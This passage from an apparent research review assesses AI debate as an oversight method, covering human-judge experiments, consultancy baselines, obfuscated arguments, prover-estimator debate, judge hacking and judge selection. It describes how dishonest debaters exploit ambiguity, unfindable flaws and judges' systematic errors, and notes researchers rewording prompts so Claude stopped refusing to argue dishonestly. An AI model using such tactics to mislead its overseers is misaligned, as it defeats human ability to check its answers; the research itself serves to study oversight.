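Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant 50% earns 0.25. Their judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. In both experiments, then, people's probabilities were worse than a constant 50% after consultancy and somewhat better after debate. But even the debate score is not far from 0.25, and overconfidence at the top of the scale persisted in both.

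### Questions that were not debated

In the transfer test that Carro and colleagues ran with 89 people, accuracy rose from 50.6% on a question answered before the debate to 58.4% on a different question answered afterwards. Besides being imprecise, this result could partly reflect an easier second question, because the test had no comparison group that answered that question without seeing a debate.

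The second question was also close to the one under debate. The researchers required debaters to argue in line with a general position on the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft exist. A reader who learned about Concorde from a debate on American policy already knew most of what they needed to answer a question about an accident involving a supersonic airliner in 2000.

### What the experiments share

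All four experiments gave the judge two answers, one of them correct, and assigned each debater one to defend. This makes judging easier in a way that can't be seen from the accuracy figures. If a judge knows that exactly one side is right, catching one debater in a decisive lie is enough to identify the correct answer. Outside the laboratory, both debaters might defend wrong answers, so a judge who caught one lying would learn little about whether the other was right.

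Sessions were also short, at about a thousand words or fewer, and a single passage or fact could often decide them. The judges were students, members of the research team, or people recruited online. None of the experiments tested specialists judging work at the edge of their own field, which is closer to the job of overseeing AI research. Specialists might do better because they know more, or worse because they have firmer opinions to defend. The AI debaters followed instructions and had not learned to win by training against a judge.

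Within those limits, there is good evidence that debate improves people's verdicts on two-option factual questions. Accuracy rose with both human and AI debaters, on questions about fiction, medicine and technology, and among people who started out neutral or mistaken. The four experiments are not fully independent, since Samuel Bowman co-wrote both studies that used stories and Julian Michael co-wrote the one on COVID-19. But Carro and colleagues, a separate group, also found a gain.

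The size of the gain is much less certain. Judges' accuracy rose by roughly 30 points when debaters could quote a text that the judges could not see and software verified the quotations. It rose by 7 to 10 points when judges had to weigh assertions and citations that they could not check. A developer who wants the larger gain would need a substitute for verified quotations. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics, but they tested neither.

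## Whether the gains survive larger gaps in knowledge and stricter comparisons

A debater who quotes a hidden story gives the judge an argument and a piece of the text at the same time, so we can't tell from the judges' accuracy which of the two helped. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested them separately, using the same collection of stories as the later debate studies. Fourteen hired writers argued for assigned answers, some right and some wrong, in up to 500 characters, and picked one to three supporting passages. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds per question and could look through the story during that time. They were given the story alone, the story and the selected passages, or the story, passages and arguments.

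About half of the questions had a wrong answer that tempted both hurried and careful readers. On those, judges were right 68% of the time with the story alone and 73% with the passages. Adding arguments to the passages did not improve accuracy further (72%). Of 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as too misleading.

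The writers had worked independently, and neither argument answered the other, so the group ran a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), in which new writers rebutted the existing arguments. The group kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and allowed them five minutes per verdict. Judges with the story and the passages were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. With arguments and counter-arguments added, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the payment scheme rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the error rates were almost identical, at 13.7% and 13.3%. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically reliable.

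Parrish's judges started with more information than Khan's, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues obtained from debates about the same stories. Khan's unaided judges saw no text and were right 60% of the time. Parrish's judges had the best quotations and were right about three-quarters of the time before seeing any arguments. Much of the 28-point gain in Khan's experiment therefore probably came from the quotations. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* draws a similar conclusion from the fact that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. But quotations can't be the whole explanation, because Michael and colleagues' judges did better in debates than in consultancies while seeing less of the story.

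### Talking to an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler kind of help, in which people talked to a chatbot. Their design, called sandwiching, uses an AI that knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and the experts' answers serve only to score the result.

Participants answered two sets of 100 four-option questions. One set came from practice exams in many subjects. The other was about stories that participants had five minutes to search, which was not enough time to read them.

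| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Person talking to the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the AI scored much higher than the AI did alone, and much higher than they did without it. But the experiment was very small, with results from four people per task. The researchers dropped a fifth participant from each task because that person had scored well above the AI without its help, at 84% on the exams and 89% on the stories. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which showed them which ways of questioning the AI worked. People overseeing an AI on questions without known answers would not have that advantage. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged both problems, and added that participants sometimes accepted false claims because the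 claims sounded confident.

The participants credited their success to cross-examination. Some put each option to the AI as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions so that the AI could not repeat itself. If cross-examination did raise their scores, the result is encouraging for oversight.

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found a different pattern in the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Those who cleared the conversation at least once were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. They suggest that some of the improvement came from participants deferring to the AI on unfamiliar questions.

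A rough calculation supports them. With four options, a person who scores 57% probably knows about 43% of the answers and guesses the rest. With simple prompting, this AI was also right 57% of the time. A person who relied on it for everything they did not know would have scored about 76%, almost exactly what the participants achieved. The close match is partly luck, since the same calculation with the AI's best score of 66% gives 80%. But the calculation shows that participants could have reached their score without any skill at evaluating the AI's claims.

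The message counts are weaker evidence than they look, because people ask more about questions they find hard and also get those questions wrong more often. Recchia and colleagues also found no such pattern for the story questions, where deference is a less plausible explanation because nobody knew the stories beforehand. Participants checked the AI on those questions by asking it for quotations and searching the story for them, which they could do because they had the text.

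### Two experiments with little room for prior knowledge

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using their specialist questions on surgery, law and Lojban. Laypeople know few of the answers, so they cannot do well by combining their knowledge with the AI's. Each question had two options. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions to discuss with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They chose the questions so that its first answer was right on three of the four. Participants received advice on cross-examination based on what had seemed to work for Bowman's participants. Half also began by reading two arguments, one for each answer, which was effectively a one-turn debate.

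Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying the AI's initial answers. Those who had read the two arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI's initial answer was wrong in 192 cases, one per participant. Participants got 72 of these right, and those who had read both arguments did better than those who had not (p < .001). In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had caught it contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that catching contradictions would not work against an AI that lied consistently.

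If the gain from reading both arguments is real, it matters a great deal, because the purpose of oversight is to find the AI's errors. But the gain comes from an exploratory analysis. A planned test of whether the arguments made people more selective about when to follow the AI found no effect (p = .48). People who read both arguments moved less toward the AI's answer in general, which could help them on the questions where the AI was wrong without making them better at recognising those questions. In that case, however, one would expect them to lose accuracy where the AI was right, and Recchia and colleagues found no such loss.

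In the second, more demanding experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability, read an answer written by GPT-4, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a third. They could not use other AI systems. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up for checking its answer. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

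The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. In the first wave of recruits, the list seemed to lower scores slightly (72% against 74%), but that difference disappeared in the second wave, whose members earned a bonus for each correct answer. Specialists who reviewed the lists for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a layperson toward the right answer. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%, so GPT-4's help does not seem to have improved the average participant's score. Two of the ten scored roughly 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment.

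Online research raised people's confidence in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

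Some increase in confidence would be reasonable. If a search would probably have exposed an error, finding nothing is evidence that there is no error. But these searches often had little chance of exposing one, because the participants didn't know what to look for. The participants did show some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since after their research they had moved further toward GPT-4's right answers than toward its wrong ones.

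Neither experiment provides much evidence about debate. Recchia and colleagues write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly", because they tested only simple aids on two-option questions. Recchia co-wrote a separate paper on debate, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

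### Debates about computer code

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a New York University group's attempt to test judges who lacked a skill rather than just the text of a story. People who could not program saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the program would produce. They had a search engine, and either two AI debaters or one consultant. If they could judge well, that would be some evidence that human experts could supervise an AI that understood things no human did.

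The group ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. The five judges had already worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. In the first pilot, GPT-4 Turbo argued about easy programs. Judges who questioned a consultant were highly accurate, and the group took this as a sign that the experiment had failed. They reasoned that a person who can't read code should be easy to fool, so the consultants defending wrong answers must have argued badly.

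The second pilot used harder programs and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Claude refused to help whenever its instructions mentioned lying or misleading, so the researchers removed that language. They also gave the dishonest side a doctored step-by-step record of the program running, to make its case more concrete. The dishonest side still made obvious mistakes, and the honest side also made too many on these harder programs.

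The group dropped the project in that form and said it was not a negative result for debate. That seems right, since an experiment with incompetent liars cannot show whether people can resist competent ones, and ten debates were too few to show much anyway. The judges also hardly used the search engine, visiting fewer than one web page per session on average. The group thought AI companies might be able to run the experiment properly, because they may have models that have not been trained to refuse such requests.

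### An adviser that is usually right

The studies that found benefits from debate compared it with consultancy, where the adviser is wrong half the time by design. This makes consultancy easy to beat. For example, a hypothetical judge who accepts 90% of an adviser's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones would judge only 70% of the answers correctly.

| 100 sessions with | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Right verdicts |
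|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser assigned the wrong answer half the time | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70 |
| Adviser that picks its own answer and is right 90% of the time | 81 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 86 |

The judge is equally good at spotting errors in both rows, but the second row has far fewer of them. A debate method that produces 80 right verdicts out of 100 scores ten points higher than the first adviser and six points lower than the second. Real judges would probably trust the second adviser more, which would raise its score further but also let more of its errors through.

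The second row, open consultancy, is also closer to how people use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

This still appears to be true. Rahman and colleagues' 2025 study of debates about COVID-19 and climate change used human judges and a capable model, but its consultants argued for assigned answers, as did those in Carro and colleagues' October 2026 study.

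Carro and colleagues' data even suggest that participants would have been right far more often if they had simply accepted the debating model's own answer than if they had weighed both sides of a debate. Before any debate, the researchers put the same kind of question to five AI models from leading companies, which were right between 85% and 93% of the time. People who had read a debate were right 59% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, which played the debaters, would presumably have done about as well as those five models if it had been free to choose its answer.

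Experiments with AI judges have been more encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared open consultancy with a form of debate in which one model proposes a solution and a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. Neither has to argue against its own assessment. On programming and logic problems, the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The judge approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more correct ones. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement.

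In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. In another experiment, Elasky and Nakasako, two of the same researchers, found no meaningful advantage for debate over a matched consultancy in either of two pairings. Whether human judges check a critic's objections would be worth testing, since Recchia's participants often accepted claims that they had tried and failed to check.

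Open consultancy may not always be the right standard. In the invented example, suppose the judge of a debate is right 80% of the time whichever side is correct, and the AI's own answers are right 90% of the time. Out of 100 answers, debate exposes 8 of the AI's 10 errors, compared with 5 for open consultancy, but rejects 18 of the 90 correct answers instead of 9. Someone who wants answers should prefer open consultancy, but someone training an AI or looking for rare but dangerous mistakes might prefer debate. Kenton and colleagues found a similar trade-off among AI judges. Debate gave no consistent advantage over open consultancy in total accuracy, but judges did better with debate when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right.

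Total accuracy therefore seems too crude a measure for choosing between methods. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the earlier debate experiments do not generalise to other oversight methods. They propose measuring how strongly a method rewards an AI for telling the truth rather than deceiving the judge. A judge who accepts everything an AI adviser says gives it no extra reward for telling the truth, however often the adviser is right.

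Open consultancy can also be harder to beat than it was in Recchia's experiments. Fabien Roger, who introduced the term in 2024, meant an adviser trained to choose and defend whichever answer the evaluator would find convincing. Recchia and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had no such training, and they acknowledge that their version was weaker.

### How both sets of results can be true

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of comparison. Carro and colleagues measured people's accuracy before and after a debate and found a gain of about 10 points. By that standard, Recchia's first experiment was more successful, since a conversation with GPT-3.5 raised accuracy by 16 points. It counts as a failure only because participants would have been even more accurate if they had copied the AI they were supposed to oversee.

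The kind of knowledge judges lack also matters. A judge who hasn't read a story may need only the right passage. The answer to a question about the law of evidence may depend on an exception to an exception, so a layperson can find a web page that supports the AI's reasoning without realising that a different rule applies. Michael and colleagues wrote that debate might work differently on harder questions or ones that draw on more specialist knowledge.

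This is only a plausible account, because no experiment has varied the kind of question while keeping everything else the same. The studies also differ in debate length, judge training and model quality, and Recchia's participants had the internet while Carro's had agreed not to look anything up.

Finally, some of the null results are imprecise. In Recchia's first experiment, the difference between people who had read both arguments and those who had not is compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about ten, so it can't rule out a benefit as large as those debate produced elsewhere. The second experiment is much more precise, because each person answered 48 questions, and it makes a benefit of more than a point or two unlikely, but only for a list of research suggestions that specialists thought were mostly unhelpful.

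## Whether people can judge arguments that were optimised to persuade them

Most experiments with human judges report how well the judges did on average across the arguments the debaters happened to produce. Training changes the mix of arguments, because an AI system rewarded for convincing a judge tries many and produces more of the ones that worked. Its arguments therefore tend to exploit the judge's weaknesses, even rare ones.

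Suppose each attempt at a false argument fools the judge 5% of the time, and a system makes 50 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

With 100 attempts it is over 99%. The judge still rejects 95% of false arguments, which would look excellent in an experiment.

The harm from a judge accepting 5% of false arguments depends on why the judge accepts them. If the judge's attention lapses at random, an argument that worked once will fail 19 times out of 20 when it is reused, and training will drop it. If the judge always falls for one false argument in twenty and never for the others, the average is the same, but a system that finds one of those arguments can win with it every time.

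Debate therefore requires the judge to prefer the honest side more than half the time against each dishonest strategy, as *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) states. A judge who makes many random mistakes can meet that condition, but one who is right 95% of the time still fails it if a single dishonest strategy wins at least half the time.

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey formalise a related distinction between worst-case and average error. They measure how far the winning answer is from the truth when both debaters play as well as possible. A debate promotes truth in the worst case if that distance stays within a set limit in every situation, and in expectation if the average distance does. A debate that gives a completely wrong answer to 2 questions in 100 and is right on the rest has an average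 error of 0.02 and a worst-case error of 1. Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), likewise expects limited human oversight to prevent harm in the average case but not necessarily in rare cases.

The 92% figure doesn't account for an honest opponent. If the opponent exposes nine in ten of the false arguments that would otherwise have worked, each attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts falls to 22%. It would take 500 attempts to reach 92% again. The opponent also improves with training, which may be why Khan and colleagues' AI judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

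The attempts are also unlikely to be independent. Fifty rewordings of one bad argument will mostly fail together, which lowers the chance that any of them succeeds. But training builds on near misses and reuses tricks across questions, which raises that chance. So the calculation shows how quickly repeated attempts can fool a judge who is usually right, but it doesn't estimate the risk from any real system.

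People seem to have weaknesses a search could find, since rhetorical style swayed the verdicts in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for cases where a system wins approval through a judge's errors rather than a correct answer. Carro and colleagues, citing Voudouris and others (2026), describe it as a known failure mode. It is easy to produce with AI judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics, and one judge's approval of its answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91% while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%.

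### OpenAI's debates between people

A team at OpenAI looked for such weaknesses in the second half of 2019. People debated each other, and whenever the dishonest side found a way to win, the team changed the rules. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

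Barnes and colleagues first planned to show transcripts to online workers and compare their accuracy with and without the debate. The workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or drew attention to something else. The team responded with a stricter format, in which each side makes a few short claims, the other side objects, the debate moves to one disputed claim, and the judge decides only the last and narrowest dispute.

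Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous wording. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water spills only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases, and it doesn't. The debater used whichever meaning suited the objection. The honest side had 250 characters to explain the switch, and often that wasn't enough.

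The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent taken from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what the dispute has since turned to, so it has to commit to one meaning or give inconsistent answers that the honest debater can show to the judge. This is simple with software, but with people the team imitated it by going back and replaying the debate whenever someone's answer seemed to depend on what had happened after that point.

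Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but did not measure its effect on a large sample of judges. AISI points out that later human experiments, such as the one by Michael and colleagues, have not used it, and lists replicating the benefit as an open problem. The OpenAI debates were informal and involved researchers and contractors, so we can't use them to estimate how often people are fooled. But they are better evidence about the worst case than most of the larger studies, because the participants were trying to find a dishonest strategy that worked.

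### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Cross-examination depends on the dishonest debater knowing what their own argument means and where it goes wrong. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that a debater can defeat cross-examination with an obfuscated argument, a long argument known to contain a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate.

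They illustrate the idea with a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly prove that such a number has factors without finding them, and finding them may be practically impossible. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, and therefore none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which, and has to choose one to dispute. If the choice is right, the dishonest debater splits that range in two, and the honest debater has to guess again. The honest debater would guess right ten times in a row in about one debate in a thousand.

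The honest debater can still say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct proof. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says probably contains an error. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think the factoring example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest side could explain to the judge why factoring is hard and checking the proof is not. The physics questions worried them more. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying, and these looked much like honest ones. They wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and each had about 30 steps when less than half finished.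 A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at the final steps, and they thought this was probably too much to ask.

A judge could refuse to believe long arguments, but would then reject many true answers. The judge could instead check steps at random, but this works only if a few wrong steps aren't enough to make the conclusion false. A judge who checks 50 steps of a 1,000-step argument has a 5% chance of finding a single wrong step, which may be all it takes to make the conclusion false. If the conclusion is false only when at least 100 steps are wrong, then whenever it is false, the same 50 checks have a more than 99% chance of finding a wrong step.

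### Prover–estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a game in which the honest side can win without finding the flaw in its opponent's argument. Three researchers who later joined them found and fixed an error in the main theorem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the corrected version in July 2026.

One AI system, the prover, answers a question and splits the argument for its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The subclaim is then split in turn, and this continues until the remaining question is small enough for a person to answer. In that last round the prover receives

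a × (h − p),

where p is the estimator's probability, h is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if false, and a is +1 if the prover called the probability too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds reward the prover in a similar way for noticing that the estimator's probability for a claim doesn't fit the probabilities it gives to the parts.

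Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims and both sides know that one is false, but not which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and calls the probability too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. Its average gain is zero because the estimator's probabilities correctly reflect the uncertainty about which subclaim is false.

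The theorem's guarantee against dishonesty, called soundness, is that for any prover there is an estimator that keeps it from gaining on average by giving wrong answers, and that needs little more computation than the prover. The bound on that computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each step can have only a few. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one using the true answers and a procedure that nobody could run in practice, so training would still have to find one.

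Completeness, the guarantee for honest provers, also assumes that the prover knows the answers to all its subclaims and that the argument is stable. In a stable argument, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a majority of studies finding that a drug works. If two-thirds of the studies support the drug, ρ is 4 however many studies there are. For a chain of 20 steps that must all hold, ρ is 20.

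The difference matters because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, the drug question needs about 64 debates and the chain needs about 8,000. If the prover has only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. It does limit the harm, but it also means debate might not help with some questions even when both AI systems know the answer. It is not known how many important questions have stable arguments.

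Even when all the assumptions hold, the result shows only that training rewards a prover for answering almost all questions correctly. A judge may still be unable to tell who is right in a particular debate.

### Mistakes by the person in the last round

In the mathematics, the person in the last round is an oracle whose answers are correct by definition. Real people make mistakes, and the scoring formula shows which kind is harmful.

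If people wrongly reject a true claim 10% of the time at random, h averages 0.9, and the estimator does best by estimating 90% instead of 100%. An estimator that gives 20% still loses heavily to an honest prover. These random errors average out over more debates or more people. But if people reject a certain kind of true claim every time, h is always 0. The estimator then does best by estimating 0%, and an honest prover loses, so both systems learn to predict the mistake.

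Asking more people helps only with the first kind of error. If 25 people each independently have a 70% chance of answering correctly, their majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 70% chance of making the same mistake, the majority is wrong just as often.

As a partial defence, Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests letting the debater who is trying to refute a claim overrule the human answer on a small fraction of questions, so that the claim survives only if its argument can withstand that many errors. The difficulty is deciding which questions to count when measuring how often people are wrong. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters influence which questions reach them. If half of the final questions came from that 1%, accuracy would fall from 99% to 50%. A reader of the post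 also asked how anyone could measure the error rate by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. Slower and more expert panels could provide better answers to compare with, but only where extra time and expertise help.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the last question will always be simple. One of their examples is how relevant a particular experiment is to deciding whether an AI system is scheming. Experts may well disagree about that, however finely the original problem is divided. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing it is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this holds for AI safety research.

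### The missing evidence about worst cases

No debate experiment described by Michael, Khan, Rahman, Carro or their colleagues trained debaters to win against human judges. Wen and colleagues came closer. They found that people approved more wrong answers from a model after RLHF, but their participants had no opposing debater to point out the errors.

A better test would search hard for false arguments that work on people, let a trained opponent reply, and show the most successful ones to new judges. Using new judges would separate arguments that work repeatedly from those that succeeded once by chance. The main result would be how often the best dishonest strategy wins as the search gets longer. If that rate levelled off well below half, it would be good evidence for debate. If it kept rising, high average accuracy would not be very reassuring. Because human verdicts are expensive, researchers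 would probably have to train the debaters against a model of human judges first. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

Prover–estimator debate needs its own tests. In its agenda, AISI lists it as untested and asks researchers to try it with human participants. Such a trial could measure whether people make consistent errors when they answer questions in the last round, and whether provers learn to steer the debate towards the questions that produce those errors.

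Ruling out rare failures by ordinary sampling takes a very large sample. To be 95% confident that a judge falls for fewer than one false argument in 1,000, an experimenter would need about 3,000 independent verdicts with no errors, and the result would cover only the kinds of argument in the sample. Once Barnes and colleagues had rules that seemed to work, they planned to test them further by choosing harder questions, inviting outsiders to defeat the rules and offering a bounty. If a dishonest strategy reliably won on even one question, they would have counted that as a negative result.

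## Whether better judges can be selected, trained or combined

The judges in most of these experiments were people whom researchers could easily recruit. A developer could instead look for people who judge arguments unusually well, train them to do it better, or have several of them vote. Irving and Askell hoped to produce "superjudges" in these ways, modelled on Tetlock's "superforecasters", the best of his amateur forecasters.

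### The forecasting evidence

Much of the evidence comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments that Tetlock's team ran during the tournament's first two years. More than 2,000 people took part in the first year, giving probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012. The team randomly assigned whether people received training and whether they worked alone or in groups. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. In the second year, the 60 best forecasters worked in five elite teams.

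The tournament used a version of the Brier score in which 0 is perfect and always forecasting 50% on a two-outcome question scores 0.5. In the second year, forecasts made midway through a question's life averaged 0.39 for untrained people working alone and 0.36 for trained ones. Ordinary teams averaged 0.32 without training and 0.28 with it, and the elite teams averaged 0.19.

Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the best forecasters slipped back toward the average in the second year, as they would have if they had merely been lucky. But they had also just joined elite teams, which may have hidden some slippage. The 0.19 therefore reflects both selection and teamwork, and doesn't measure how well the same people would have done alone.

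The benefits of training and teams are also in dispute. Participants chose which questions to answer and when, and an election is easier to predict the day before than three months before. The benefits remained when the original analysis compared scores within each question and adjusted for the date of each person's first forecast. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* and found that the benefits shrank, vanished or sometimes reversed once they accounted for participants' choices of question and timing. Mellers replies in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing questions and timing well is part of forecasting skill, and proposes a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.

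Even if Mellers is right about forecasting, good timing doesn't help a judge who receives a finished transcript. Skill at choosing questions might still help if judges are allowed to decline the ones they can't answer.

The analogy has two larger weaknesses. First, the tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, after which the team could score every forecast. Debate is meant for questions that nobody can score in this way. Second, nobody arranges world events to fool a particular forecaster, whereas an AI system trained through debate learns which arguments work on its judges. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that someone could resist those arguments.

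### Selecting judges

Finding good judges takes many verdicts per person. If 100 judges each had a 60% chance of judging a debate correctly, about 13 of them would score 75% or better on 20 debates by luck alone. In the studies by Liu and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, each person judged one debate, so neither study can show which people judge well.

Some experimenters have selected their judges to prepare for an experiment, but not to test whether selection works. Khan and colleagues kept 21 of 30 judges and reported 88% accuracy, but it is unclear how much the selection contributed. Parrish and colleagues kept the best 16 of 32, and those judges still gained nothing measurable from reading arguments.

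Rahman and colleagues used a filter that favoured people who had engaged and explained themselves well in consultancies, which can be judged without knowing the correct answers. In the COVID-19 sessions, the people selected started only about one point (mainstream views) or three points (sceptics) more accurate than the whole group had been before consultancy, so the filter did not pick people who knew much more about the subject. It may have picked people who were better at following a debate, but this can't be checked because nobody who failed the filter judged one.

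A few findings hint at what to look for in a judge. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, two of the ten people who researched questions without AI help did far better than average. This suggests that people differ greatly in their ability to find answers, though not necessarily to judge arguments. Carro and colleagues found that people who were less confident before a debate gained about four points more from it than confident people, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

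Irving and Askell suggest comparing a candidate judge's verdicts with those of other judges, people given more time, or experts. Agreement with other judges is the easiest of these to check but probably the riskiest, because if most candidates share a misconception, selecting for agreement removes the people who don't. Credentials may not be a good substitute, since Irving and Askell note that political experts may forecast worse than non-experts.

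### Training judges, and whether the skill carries over

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned judges of AI debates to training or no training and compared their verdicts. Khan and colleagues trained all their judges. Recchia and colleagues gave everyone in their first experiment advice on cross-examining the AI. Bowman and colleagues showed all their participants the correct answer after every question. In each case, the effect of training can't be separated from the effects of the rest of the experiment.

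Debiasing is the kind of training with the best evidence from a related field, because the forecasting team did assign people to it at random. Its effect was modest even in the team's own analysis, about 0.03 or 0.04 on the scores above. The training taught people to estimate probabilities, which is only part of judging arguments.

Teaching people to recognise bad arguments seems closer to the task. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) studies AI tutors that do this through questioning, and scores them on how often their dialogues avoid a list of faults. That measures the quality of the teaching, and people with a good tutor could still miss fallacies afterwards. Three experienced annotators also checked dialogues of about 700 words for the project, and even they found it difficult. The debates that Carro's participants read were almost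 as long.

Training judges to spot particular fallacies might also make them suspicious of sound arguments, so an experiment would have to count both the false claims they catch and the true ones they reject. An AI system in training would stop using the tricks that judges had learned to spot and try others, so the experiment should test judges on tricks their lessons did not cover.

Irving and Askell also mention argument mapping, which means diagramming which claims support which. It might help with the long arguments that troubled Barnes and Christiano, since a judge could see where a disputed step fits. It would not help the judge find a flaw that neither debater can locate. Nobody seems to have tried it with judges of AI debates. The research agenda that AISI based on Irving and Askell's paper also barely mentions training. Its closest question is whether people can learn how long to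 spend on each choice, given that very easy and hopeless ones both deserve little time.

It is even less clear whether skill carries over between subjects. The forecasting tournament covered many countries and events, but all its questions were geopolitical. The transfer test by Carro and colleagues covered only one technology and measured changes in belief.

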